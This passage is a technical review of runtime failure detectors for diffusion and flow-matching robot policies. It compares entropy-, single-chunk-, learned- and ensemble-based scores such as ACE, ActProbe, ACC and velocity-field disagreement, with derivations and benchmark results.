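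Variance can still be a good score. For the π0 policy on simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, *SAFE* found that the variance of the gripper commands alone separated failures from successes better than any other method tested on tasks held out from training. This may be because a gripper command is close to a yes-or-no choice. With only two possible values, variance is highest when the samples split evenly and falls as they agree more, so it ranks batches exactly as entropy would.

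### Why entropy ranks plans differently

In the FIPER paper, Römer and colleagues observe that the variety in demonstrations is usually discrete. For example, a robot can pick up object A, B or C, or grasp from the side or from above. They conclude that when a rollout is going well, every sampled plan should clearly belong to one of the available modes. Entropy measures this better than variance because it depends on how many different places the samples occupy and how evenly they fill them, but not on how far apart those places are.

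For example, if an action is a single number between −1 and +1, the range can be divided into 20 bins of width 0.1. If a share $p_c$ of the samples falls into bin $c$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$ bits.

| Samples | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All at +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread evenly over two neighbouring bins | 0.003 | 1 |
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 1 | 1 |
| A third each at −1, 0 and +1 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
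| Spread evenly from −1 to +1 | 0.33 | 4.32 |

Variance is three times as high for the choice between −1 and +1 as for the even spread, but entropy is more than four times as high for the even spread (ln 20 = 3.00, against ln 2 = 0.69). If −1 and +1 are the two ways round an obstacle and 0 is a collision, a monitor should score the even spread higher, as entropy does.

Entropy also has a counterpart to the formula for two routes. If the left-hand and right-hand plans share no bins,

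$$E = E_w + wE_L + (1-w)E_R$$

where $E_L$ and $E_R$ are the entropies within the groups and $E_w$ is the entropy of the choice between them. With two routes, $E_w$ is at most 1 bit, however far apart they are. In the example with routes 20 cm apart, becoming three times less precise adds about 1.6 bits if the bins are narrow enough.

A choice between valid plans still raises the score. A policy that divides its samples evenly among six equally good and precise plans has an entropy of 2.6 bits at each timestep where the plans differ, while a policy with only one such plan has zero entropy. Samples that differ trivially but fall on both sides of a bin edge also get the same entropy as a real choice between left and right, as the table's second row shows.

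The assumption that valid plans fall into discrete groups also has exceptions. People may grasp a long handle anywhere along its length, and a policy that has learned this will produce scattered plans even when nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that varied demonstrations can raise the scores of successful calibration rollouts. Higher scores raise the alarm threshold, so the monitor may miss failures.

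The samples also may not show every valid action. Chi and colleagues found that their Push-T policy used both sides about equally often, but *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a task in which policies favored one of two valid directions for rotating a T-shaped block. Although every training batch contained clockwise and counterclockwise rotations equally, each of ten training runs produced a policy that could use one direction almost exclusively. For such a policy, having two valid routes would not inflate the variance, so entropy would have less of an advantage over variance.

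### How FIPER computes action-chunk entropy

The ideal score would be the entropy of the policy's distribution over whole chunks. Römer and colleagues cannot compute it directly because the probability of a given chunk is not available, and estimating the entropy from samples would take far too many. Even for a one-dimensional action with 20 bins, a chunk of 8 actions has 20⁸, or about 26 billion, possible combinations. They therefore compute an entropy for each future timestep and sum these to get the action-chunk entropy (ACE).

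1. Before deployment, they find the range $R_d$ of the actions in the calibration rollouts along each dimension $d$. The width of a cell along that dimension is $\alpha R_d$, where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1.
2. At each inference, the monitor draws $B$ chunks and converts their actions into positions of the *end effector*, the gripper or tool at the end of the robot's arm.
3. For each future timestep $t+i$, it lays a grid over the $B$ positions. The number of bins along dimension $d$ is the range of the sampled positions divided by the cell width, rounded up:

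$$N_d^i = \left\lceil \frac{\max_j a^{(j)}_{t+i,d} - \min_j a^{(j)}_{t+i,d}}{\alpha R_d} \right\rceil$$

4. It counts the samples $n_c^i$ in each cell $c$ of the grid and computes the entropy from the shares $p_c^i = n_c^i/B$:

$$\hat E_i = -\sum_c p_c^i \log_2 p_c^i$$

5. It adds the entropies over the chunk:

$$s_{\mathrm{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat E_i$$

The grid divides each dimension into bins, and each cell combines one bin from every dimension, so in three dimensions the cells are small boxes. Basing their width on the calibration rollouts matters because if the monitor instead stretched 20 bins to fit each batch, a tight cluster would fill as many bins as a wide one and get a similar score.

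The choice of $\alpha$ has much the same effect as the bandwidth in STAC. If the cells are wider than the gap between two routes, both routes can fall into one cell, and the entropy is zero. If the cells are very narrow, nearly every sample has its own cell, and the entropy is close to its maximum of $\log_2 B$, which is 5 bits per timestep for 32 samples. Once every sample has its own cell, the score stops rising even if the plans scatter further. Small batches also make the estimate too low. If the true distribution is uniform over 20 cells, its entropy is 4.32 bits, but 32 samples give an estimate of about 3.8 bits on average.

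Römer and colleagues use end-effector positions partly to limit the number of dimensions and partly because the robot does its task in physical space. High entropy in these positions means that the policy is uncertain about the path, for example where to grasp an object, while high entropy in joint velocities does not necessarily mean this. They also tried full poses, which add the end effector's orientation, and saw no improvement. Because ACE uses positions alone, it does not directly reflect uncertainty about when to close the gripper, although the gripper was the most useful part of the action in *SAFE*'s test with π0.

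### What the sum over timesteps discards

ACE treats each timestep separately, so it does not record which early and later positions belong to the same plan. This follows from the formula, though Römer and colleagues do not test it. In the table below, each plan has two timesteps, and each position is −1 (left) or +1 (right).

| Plans in the batch | ACE (bits) | Entropy of whole plans (bits) |
|---|---|---|
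| (−1, −1) and (+1, +1) | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| All four combinations, once each | 2 | 2 |

Each plan stays on its side in the first batch and crosses over in the second, which could mean driving through the obstacle. ACE gives both batches the same score because each has half its positions on the left and half on the right at every timestep. The exact entropy of whole plans would not separate them either, because entropy only counts alternatives and does not measure whether they are sensible. Whole-plan entropy would separate the first batch from the third, in which a plan's first position does not help predict its second, but ACE cannot.

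The loss grows with the length of the chunk. Over 8 timesteps, two plans that each keep to one side give an ACE of 8 bits, and so does a large batch of plans that choose a side at random at every timestep, even though the first batch contains one decision and the second contains eight. This may not matter much in practice, since diffusion and flow-matching policies draw whole chunks at once and tend to produce plans that are consistent across timesteps. But they are not guaranteed to do so in unfamiliar situations, where the monitor is most needed.

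ACE and STAC also respond differently to changes over time. When an evenly split policy commits to one side, STAC's distance rises, and Römer and colleagues argue that STAC therefore flags ordinary decisions as failures. ACE's entropy per timestep falls from 1 bit to 0. If the policy stays undecided for ten inferences, however, ACE adds the full entropy of the split each time, while STAC's distance stays near zero. ACE would miss a robot that switches back and forth between two sides if its sampled plans are tightly clustered at each inference, because the entropy is then zero each time.

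### From the score to an alarm

To keep isolated high values from raising alarms, FIPER adds up the scores in a sliding window of the last $w$ inferences:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{j=0}^{w-1} s_{\mathrm{ACE}}(t - jk)$$

Early in the rollout, the sum covers only the inferences so far.

Römer and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 50 inferences and three kinds of threshold. For each method, they report the combination that gave the best timestep-wise accuracy (TWA) across all the tasks. For ACE, this was a window of 45 and a threshold that varies over the rollout with the calibration scores at the same moment. This window is longer than any Push-T or Push Chair rollout in their data, which last at most 38 and 22 inferences, so in those two tasks it never drops a score and ACE becomes a running total like STAC's.

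The settings were chosen partly using the test rollouts, so the numbers are probably somewhat better than a new user would get. This kind of threshold has no bound on false alarms, because it treats each moment separately. The other two kinds have a bound for familiar conditions, but Römer and colleagues found that they gave later alarms.

### The five tasks

The FIPER experiments cover three simulated tasks and two real ones.

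- In **Sorting**, a simulated arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours. The unfamiliar versions change the blocks' dimensions and the boxes' positions. If a block falls off the table outside its box, the rollout ends early as a failure.
- In **Stacking**, a simulated arm learns to stack three blocks on a target area, which it can do in six arrangements. The policy seldom finished the whole stack, so a rollout counts as a success once one block is in place. The unfamiliar versions change the block sizes and the target's location, and the arm often fails because it cannot grasp a block.
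- **Push-T** and **Push Chair** use the rollouts that Agia and colleagues recorded for Sentinel.
- In **Pretzel**, a real arm folds a rope into a pretzel shape with three crossings. The unfamiliar versions shift the rope's starting position or twist it about its own axis. A twisted rope bends differently and springs back after the robot has laid it down, so the first camera image does not reveal the problem.

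Sorting and Stacking use flow-matching policies, and the other three tasks use diffusion policies.

| | Sorting | Stacking | Push-T | Pretzel | Push Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Flow matching | Flow matching | Diffusion | Diffusion | Diffusion |
| Prediction horizon, $H$ | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Execution horizon, $k$ | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Samples per inference, $B$ | 32 | 32 | 256 | 30 | 256 |
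| Calibration rollouts | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Test rollouts, familiar | 100 | 200 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Test rollouts, unfamiliar | 300 | 600 | 150 | 20 | 20 |
| Success rate, familiar | 89% | 60% | 40% | – | – |
| Success rate, unfamiliar | 57% | 36% | 29% | 50% | 67% |

The 67% success rate for Push Chair is odd, because 20 rollouts cannot give exactly that figure, and Agia and colleagues describe 10 successes and 10 failures.

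### How ACE performs alone

FIPER raises an alarm only when ACE is high and a second score indicates that the observations are unfamiliar. Römer and colleagues also report results for ACE alone, averaged over ten thresholds, for tolerated false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%.

| Task | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy | TWA | Normalized detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
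| Sorting | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Stacking | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Push-T | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Pretzel | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Push Chair | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

ACE's average balanced accuracy of 0.74 is well above chance and higher than STAC's 0.68 in the same tests. ACE detected 92% of failures, on average a quarter of the way through the maximum rollout length. But it also raised an alarm in 44% of successful rollouts, far more than the tolerated rates. One reason is that the threshold comes without a bound. Another is that many of the successes came from unfamiliar conditions, which no bound would cover.

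False alarms at this rate would make ACE hard to use alone on a good policy. If a policy succeeds in 90% of its rollouts and these rates hold, about four out of five alarms will be false. That might be acceptable if each alarm only makes the robot pause briefly, but it would be costly on an assembly line where a person has to check every alarm.

Rope folding gave the best result, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The detector flagged all ten failures, on average around the ninth of at most 70 inferences. That is early, perhaps suspiciously so, since it also flagged 36% of successful rollouts. The sample is also small, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate runs from 69% to 100%.

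ACE did better on the three diffusion tasks than on the two flow-matching ones, except that it did slightly better on Stacking than on Push-T. This is weak evidence of a difference between the two kinds of policy, because the tasks, network designs and chunk lengths also differed.

Comparing failures in familiar conditions with successes in unfamiliar ones is more telling, because a score that only detected novelty would be higher for the successes. Römer and colleagues found that ACE was clearly higher for the failures on average, so it carries some information about failure itself. However, they also found that the gap between failures and successes was generally smaller for action-based scores than for observation-based ones, and concluded that failures are harder to detect from a policy's outputs than from its inputs.

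The FIPER experiments do not include variance as a baseline, so they do not show how much of ACE's performance comes from using entropy. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) later tested ACE on generalist policies with ten samples per inference. ACE's balanced accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.67, which was not clearly better than that of a score based on the samples' covariance.

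## The view that one chunk per inference is enough

STAC and ACE both need a batch of plans at every inference. Generating one takes little compute for a small diffusion policy but a lot for a generalist policy with billions of parameters. *VLA-FAIL* tested both scores with 32 samples on two generalist policies, π0.5 (the successor to π0, with 3.6 billion parameters) and X-VLA (0.9 billion). Neither score could run in real time on a high-end graphics card, so the comparison used recordings. The paper's own monitor added 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77 and 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136.

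The robot already receives one chunk per inference, and comparing it with the unexecuted part of the previous chunk takes almost no extra computation. Several papers argued in 2026 that this comparison captures enough of the signal. The earliest of these, *Rewind-IL* (2026), uses the discrepancy between overlapping chunks to decide when a robot should return to an earlier checkpoint and try again. *PATCH* (2026), which proposes a different monitor, describes Rewind-IL as outperforming FIPER.

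### What one pair of chunks measures

Agia and colleagues had rejected this comparison because two sampled plans can differ even when nothing is wrong. Some algebra shows how much of a problem this is. Let $x$ be the unexecuted part of the old chunk and $y$ the matching part of the new one. If the two draws are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert m_{\text{old}} - m_{\text{new}}\rVert^2 + V_{\text{old}} + V_{\text{new}}$$

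where $m$ is the average plan and $V$ the variance of the plans at each inference. The first term is a shift between inferences, and the other two are sample spread. A single pair of chunks therefore gives a noisy reading of both temporal inconsistency and spread, and it cannot tell them apart.

In the earlier example of a policy that stays evenly split between $-1$ (left) and $+1$ (right), STAC's distance is near zero with a large enough batch. The squared difference between two single draws is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so it averages 2 even though the action distribution hasn't changed.

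The draws are not quite independent, because the robot has already executed the first part of the old chunk. If it has started to go left, the next camera image shows it on the left, and most new plans will probably continue left. Chi and colleagues saw this in Push-T, where the policy kept to one side within each rollout. Comparing single chunks also has an advantage over STAC, which doesn't use the plan the robot followed. If a policy's plans were split between left and right, and all go right once the robot is already going right, STAC's distance rises but the single-chunk difference stays at zero.

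The two approaches are closely related because, with one sample per batch, the formula for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) reduces to $2 - 2\kappa(x,y)$, which increases with the squared difference and levels off at 2.

### ActProbe

Huang and colleagues built ActProbe on two numbers. The first is the *temporal consistency error* (TCE), the mean squared difference on the overlap. If $a_{t+i|t}$ is the action that the policy plans at timestep $t$ for timestep $t+i$, and each action has $D$ components, then

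$$\mathrm{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-k)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-k-1}\lVert a_{t+i|t-k} - a_{t+i|t}\rVert^2$$

The second is the *action chunk magnitude* (ACM), the length of the whole chunk treated as one vector:

$$\mathrm{ACM}_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lVert a_{t+i|t}\rVert^2}$$

Huang and colleagues expect small, smooth motions when a task is going well and oversized corrections before a failure. This only makes sense if the actions are velocities or changes in position. If they are absolute target positions, ACM would mostly measure how far the gripper is from the coordinate origin.

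A small neural network turns these numbers into a probability of failure.

1. At each inference, the monitor computes TCE and ACM and rescales them to a common range. It adds the elapsed time as a fraction of the time limit.
2. A recurrent network (an LSTM) uses these three inputs to update a running summary of the rollout.
3. A second small network combines the summary with the three current inputs and outputs the probability. Its direct access to the inputs lets it respond to a sudden jump as well as to a slow drift.
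4. The monitor keeps the highest probability so far and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Huang and colleagues set the threshold on held-out successes, by default for a 15% false-alarm rate.

The recurrent network also receives the written task instruction. A language model converts it into a vector once, and this *task embedding* sets the summary's starting value. The detector has about 24,000 parameters and takes roughly 3 milliseconds per call.

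Unlike STAC and ACE, ActProbe trains on labelled failures. It labels every timestep of a failed rollout "failure", including those before anything went wrong, and gives every timestep of a successful rollout the opposite label. Training therefore requires recorded failures, which Römer and colleagues wanted to avoid in FIPER. Fewer failures need to be recorded if a detector trained on some tasks also works on others, so the tests on unseen tasks matter most.

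### How early ActProbe separates failures from successes

The experiments cover five combinations of a generalist policy and a simulated benchmark. The LIBERO benchmark contains tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa contains household tasks. All detectors trained on the same 50 rollouts per task. The table gives the ROC-AUC, in percent, over the first quarter of each rollout. SAFE-MLP, the strongest competing detector on average, is a version of the SAFE detector that reads the policy's internal activations and learns from labelled failures.

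| Policy and benchmark | ActProbe, seen tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen tasks | ActProbe, unseen tasks | SAFE-MLP, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 80.1 | 77.3 | 71.4 | 58.9 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 76.3 | 80.9 | 73.8 | 67.9 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa single-stage | 77.4 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa single-stage | 70.0 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 71.0 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa multi-stage | 82.7 | 74.7 | – | – |

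ActProbe averages 75.8%, which is 4.6 points above SAFE-MLP. The lead is 9.0 points on unseen tasks and about 1 point on seen tasks. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that internal activations mix a scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a detector that uses them overfits to the training scenes.

The overlap between consecutive chunks is useful for detecting failures even without training. A plain single-chunk version of STAC averaged 68% on the three unseen-task tests where it applied, compared with 64% for SAFE-MLP and 74% for ActProbe.

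OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so its successive predictions don't overlap. Huang and colleagues instead use the difference between successive actions, which measures how abruptly the robot's motion changes, not whether its plans conflict. ActProbe still reached 73.8% on unseen tasks, so some of its success does not come from detecting disagreement between plans.

Elapsed time could also explain some of ActProbe's performance. Suppose the time limit is 100 inferences, a successful rollout ends after 40, and a failed one runs to the limit. The first quarter covers 10 inferences of the success but 25 of the failure, so a detector that only counted inferences would give the failure a higher score. The rollouts in the ActProbe experiments vary in length, and if they ended on success, this effect would raise the AUC. *VLA-FAIL* avoided the problem in its real-world tests by letting every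 rollout run to the time limit, so that length could not reveal the outcome. Huang and colleagues do not report results for a detector given only the time and the task, which would show how large the effect is. SAFE's recurrent version could also count inferences, so the effect would not necessarily favour ActProbe over every rival.

The task embedding matters. For GR00T's coffee tasks, the AUC was 82.3% with the correct instruction, 62.8% for a version without instructions, and 40.0% with an instruction from an unrelated category. The same amount of disagreement apparently means different things in different tasks, and a score with one fixed formula cannot account for this.

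### The overlap against fresh samples

Huang and colleagues also tested directly whether extra samples help. For π0.5 on single-stage RoboCasa tasks, they compared disagreement computed from the overlap with disagreement computed from several chunks resampled at the same inference. They measured disagreement by squared difference, MMD and the entropy used in ACE. The figures are again early ROC-AUC in percent.

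| Detector | Squared difference, seen / unseen | MMD, seen / unseen | Entropy, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled chunks, small network | 62.5 / 68.2 | 61.7 / 57.5 | 63.0 / 60.6 |
| Overlap, small network | 64.3 / 70.5 | 64.9 / 62.3 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Overlap, full ActProbe network | 69.7 / 72.1 | 67.6 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 62.7 |

With squared difference and the same small network, the overlap scores about 2 points higher. With MMD, it scores 3 to 5 points higher. With entropy, it scores 3 points lower on seen tasks and the same on unseen ones. The recurrent part of the network helps mainly on seen tasks.

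These results support the squared difference as a measure for two chunks, but they provide little evidence about STAC or ACE in their original form. An entropy score computed from only two chunks is either 0 or 1 bit at each timestep, so it doesn't measure how large the disagreement is. If the bandwidth is fixed, MMD between two single chunks ranks pairs in the same order as the squared difference. The 8-point gap between them on unseen tasks therefore probably comes from the bandwidth or another detail of the calculation.

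The more relevant comparison is with the full FIPER monitor, which needs a batch of samples but no labelled failures. In the same test, it reached 67.0% on seen tasks and 71.0% on unseen ones, 2.7 and 1.1 points behind ActProbe. The 1.1-point gap is smaller than the 1.7-point difference between ActProbe's two reported scores on unseen tasks, 72.1% in this test and 73.8% in the main comparison. These results suggest that one chunk per inference, with labelled failures for training, does about as well as a batch without them. If no labelled failures are available, this test gives no reason to prefer one chunk except that it takes less computation.

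### Trials on a humanoid robot

Huang and colleagues then applied the detector they had trained on GR00T in simulation to recordings of a real Unitree G1-D humanoid, keeping the simulation threshold. The robot had to pick up a pear or a milk carton and place it in a dish, in 12 trials with each object. A judgement was correct if the detector raised an alarm in a failed trial or raised none in a successful one.

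| Task | ActProbe | Single-chunk STAC | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Milk carton | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

ActProbe did best, but its 11 correct judgements out of 24 are a poor result. In any set of 12 trials, either a monitor that always raises an alarm or one that never does will be right at least 6 times. ActProbe did not beat the better of these two in either task.

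The single-chunk STAC result is also strange, since even coin flips would almost never be wrong all 12 times. The simplest explanation is that nearly all the pear trials had the same outcome and the threshold from simulation was badly off. This is a guess, because Huang and colleagues do not report how many trials succeeded. If it is right, the trials mainly tested whether a threshold transfers from simulation to a real robot, and do not show whether the scores could rank real failures above real successes.

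ActProbe was more useful for training. Huang and colleagues used it to cut short rollouts that were likely to fail while they improved GR00T with reinforcement learning on one simulated task. The policy reached the baseline's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions, though part of the saving came from restarting the simulation immediately after each success. They also retrained the detector at every step. False alarms matter less in this setting because each one loses only a single simulated rollout.

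### Action chunk consistency

*VLA-FAIL* does without labelled failures. Its *action chunk consistency* score (ACC) measures the disagreement on the overlap relative to how far the robot plans to move. For each dimension $d$ of the gripper's position, the monitor first finds the range of the new plan over the overlap:

$$v_d = \max\left(\max_i a_{t+i,d|t} - \min_i a_{t+i,d|t},\; v_{\min}\right)$$

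The paper calls this the average velocity, though it is really a distance. The raw score divides the absolute differences by it and averages them:

$$\hat s_t = \frac{1}{D(H-k)}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d}\sum_{i=0}^{H-k-1}\left|a_{t+i,d|t-k} - a_{t+i,d|t}\right|$$

Here $D = 3$, since ACC uses only the position. If two plans differ by 1 cm along one axis while the robot moves 10 cm, that axis contributes 0.1 before averaging over the axes. If the robot moves only 2 cm, it contributes 0.5. Dividing by the robot's movement reflects the idea that a small conflict matters more during slow, precise work. The floor $v_{\min}$ keeps the score from becoming very large when the robot is almost still. On the real robot, performance dropped sharply when the floor was below 0.01.

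The normalization helped most in simulation. On the long tasks of LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with added disturbances, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve for X-VLA from 0.75 to 0.96. The real-world gains were mostly a few hundredths, and in one task the area for X-VLA fell from 0.90 to 0.83.

The monitor then smooths the score:

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-k} + 0.1\,\hat s_t$$

A single conflict adds only a tenth of its value to the score, and half of that is gone after about seven inferences. A persistent conflict takes about seven inferences to reach half its full effect. The smoothing therefore filters out ordinary changes of plan but delays the alarm. Unlike STAC's running total, the score also falls once the plans agree, so it does not drift towards the threshold during a long successful run.

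For the real tasks, the threshold comes from 20 successful rollouts and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%. With so few rollouts, the threshold equals the highest peak score among them, so one unusual success can make the monitor much less sensitive. The complete monitor, VLA-FAIL, also raises an alarm when the policy's internal features look unfamiliar, but the results below are for ACC alone.

### ACC against STAC

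The real-world tests cover six tasks in familiar and unfamiliar layouts, usually with about 80 rollouts per policy. STAC used 32 samples. *VLA-FAIL* compares the scores by the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no threshold. For a random score, this area is roughly the share of rollouts that failed.

| Task | X-VLA: STAC | X-VLA: ACC | π0.5: STAC | π0.5: ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
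| Stack two blocks | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Put cubes in a drawer | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Stack cups | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Toy kitchen | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Stack two T-shapes | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Toy mixer | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

ACC wins nine of the twelve comparisons. It also beats ACE, again with 32 samples, in ten of twelve. This is the best evidence that a robot can do without extra samples, because neither ACC nor the methods it was compared with were trained on failures.

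The paper suggests that ACC raises fewer false alarms when a policy chooses between modes, because it compares new plans only with the one the robot followed. The example of the policy settling on the right shows that this mechanism is real, but it does not explain these results well. ACC should have its largest advantage in cup stacking, the task with deliberately varied demonstrations, yet STAC was slightly ahead there with both policies.

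STAC's results on X-VLA need another explanation because they are worse than chance in five of the six tasks, with successes tending to get higher scores than failures. Successful robots may have returned to their starting position and waited until time ran out. STAC's bandwidth followed the typical distance between samples, so tiny differences between nearly identical plans may have counted as large ones during the wait. ACC's floor prevents this. If so, the X-VLA columns show the benefit of a floor more than the benefit of single samples. The π0.5 columns are then the fairer comparison, and ACC's lead there is much smaller, with an average of 0.83 against STAC's 0.78.

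On LIBERO-Plus, with more than 2,300 rollouts in each of four groups of tasks, the better score depended on the policy. STAC averaged 1.00 on X-VLA and ACC 0.96, but on π0.5 STAC averaged 0.45 and ACC 0.75. Because ACC was never far behind STAC and did much better on π0.5, it looks like the safer choice for a new policy, even if sampling took no compute.

### The nearest-sample result

One earlier finding seems to contradict all this: the false alarms of the closest-plan distance that Agia and colleagues tested against STAC. With $x$ for the unexecuted part of the current plan and $y_1, \dots, y_B$ for the new plans, this score is

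$$S = \min_{b}\lVert x - y_b\rVert$$

With familiar boxes in Close Box, it caught every failure, raised no alarm in 97% of successes and was about 2 seconds faster than STAC. With rescaled boxes it still caught every failure, but the share of successes with no alarm fell to 27%, while STAC's stayed at 93%.

This does not test TCE or ACC, because the monitor draws a batch of plans and picks the best match. When a policy has several modes, the batch will usually contain a plan for the side the robot is already on, so sampling a different side is less likely to raise the score than it would be with a single draw. With one mode, the batch makes less difference. If all 144 numbers in a trimmed Close Box plan varied independently, the nearest of 32 plans would be only about a tenth closer than a typical one. Real plans vary in fewer independent ways, so the true gain is larger, but the result is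 still a reason for caution about single-chunk scores.

Random sampling from several modes may explain the score's false alarms in Push-T, but it explains those in Close Box less convincingly, because the plans there have little variety. The running total is a more likely cause. It keeps growing because the distance to the nearest plan is never quite zero, and that distance has no upper limit. The threshold was set on familiar boxes, so a robot's total could exceed it if the robot closes an unfamiliar box slowly or with many small corrections, even if nothing is going wrong. MMD, by contrast, is close to zero for similar batches and can't exceed 2 at any inference.

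ACC changes several of these things at once, including averaging instead of summing and measuring each conflict relative to the planned motion. With thresholds set from 20 successes, its true negative rate on the real tasks ranged from 75% to 100%, even though the tests included unfamiliar layouts. But it also missed failures. For π0.5, it caught 89% in the toy kitchen, but only 35% with the T-shapes and 17% with the mixer. Its ranking in the mixer task was good (0.85), so the threshold was probably too high.

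Learning could also help because a network trained on labelled outcomes can learn that some level of disagreement is normal for a task, provided that its training rollouts include successes with that level. ActProbe's AUCs cannot be used to tell whether this prevents a problem like the one in Close Box, because if every unfamiliar rollout has a raised score, failures can still rank above successes while a fixed threshold flags them all. But Huang and colleagues also tested fixed thresholds, which they set on successes from the training tasks. As they varied the tolerated false-alarm rate, ActProbe gave a better trade-off between F1 and detection time than its rivals in most settings, by 12.7% on average. In three of the settings, its true negative rate behaved much the same on unseen tasks as on seen ones. This suggests that a learned detector's threshold can carry over to new tasks in simulation,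 though it did not carry over well to the humanoid, where the robot and the surroundings were also new.

Single samples should also be more reliable when a policy's plans vary less, because the two variance terms shrink and one draw represents the distribution well. *VLA-FAIL* offers some support for this from two policies. To give useful entropies on the real robot, ACE needed grid cells 50 times narrower, relative to the range of motion, for X-VLA than for π0.5. This suggests that X-VLA's samples are much more tightly bunched, and ACC did better on X-VLA, with an average area under the curve of 0.95 against 0.83 for π0.5. Part of that gap is because X-VLA failed more often, which raises the area under the curve for any score. Nobody has yet tested the idea directly by varying the number of modes while keeping the policy and the task the same.

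## The view that copies of the model should agree

STAC, ACE and the single-chunk scores all use the plans of one policy, so they cannot reliably distinguish a choice between good moves from a lack of knowledge. Römer and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the policy with a second copy trained on the same data. If the data show what to do in a situation, both copies should have learned it, including any real choice between two routes. If the data contain nothing similar, each copy's plans depend on chance differences in training, so they will probably differ.

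The distance between two plans, one drawn from each copy, can rise because several plans are valid as well as because the copies disagree. The expected squared distance between independent draws includes the spread of both copies' plans. In a small navigation task from *Diff-DAgger*, separately trained policies chose very different actions at the point where two good routes around a circle diverge.

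Römer and colleagues instead compare the velocity fields that flow-matching policies follow to turn noise into a plan. A monitor can feed the same partly noisy chunk to both copies and measure how much their velocities differ, a score they call *velocity-field disagreement* (VFD). If both copies have learned the same even split between left and right, their velocities are identical and the score is zero.

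### From ignorance to velocity fields

The derivation starts from epistemic uncertainty, the entropy of the pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the individual models. This equals the mutual information between the plan $A$ and the network weights $\theta$, which is how much a plan would reveal about which model produced it:

$$I(A;\theta \mid o,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(A\mid o)\,\|\,p(A\mid o,\mathcal{D})\big)\right]$$

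Here $o$ is the observation, $\mathcal{D}$ the training data, $p_\theta$ the plan distribution of one model, and $p(A\mid o,\mathcal{D})$ the pooled distribution of all plausible models. With only $M$ copies, their average stands in for the pool. KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence from an average is never more than the average of the divergences:

$$I \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_i\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_j p_j\Big) \le \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$$

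That leaves the divergence between two copies. Calculating it directly would require the probabilities of individual plans, which take too much computation. Römer and colleagues prove that velocities are enough:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}_{A^s\sim p_1^s}\left[\lVert u_1(A^s,o,s)-u_2(A^s,o,s)\rVert^2\right]ds$$

In this formula, $s$ is the flow time, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the exact velocity fields that generate the two distributions, and $p_1^s$ is the first copy's distribution of partly noisy chunks at time $s$.

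The proof follows the divergence as the noise turns into a plan. At $s=0$ both copies have the same noise distribution, so the divergence is zero. From there it grows at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}_{A^s\sim p_1^s}\left[(u_1-u_2)\cdot(\nabla\log p_1^s-\nabla\log p_2^s)\right]$$

For the straight training paths of flow matching, the gradient of the log density at a point $x$ is $(s\,u-x)/(1-s)$. The two gradients therefore differ by $\frac{s}{1-s}(u_1-u_2)$. Substituting this difference into the growth rate gives the weighted squared difference inside the integral.

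### A check on two bell curves

One can test the identity on a plan that is a single number. Let the copies' plans follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance $v$ and means $D$ apart, for which the textbook KL divergence is $D^2/(2v)$. At any partly noisy value, the velocity is the gap between the average compatible plan and that value, divided by $1-s$. Working this out for both copies gives

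$$u_1-u_2 = \frac{D(1-s)}{s^2v+(1-s)^2}$$

The difference is the same at every noisy value, so the expectation drops out. Substituting $r=s/(1-s)$ then gives

$$\int_0^1\frac{D^2\,s(1-s)}{\left(s^2v+(1-s)^2\right)^2}\,ds = D^2\int_0^\infty\frac{r}{(1+vr^2)^2}\,dr = \frac{D^2}{2v}$$

as it should. The score thus measures the gap between copies relative to their precision: a 1 cm gap counts four times as much if both copies' standard deviations are half as large.

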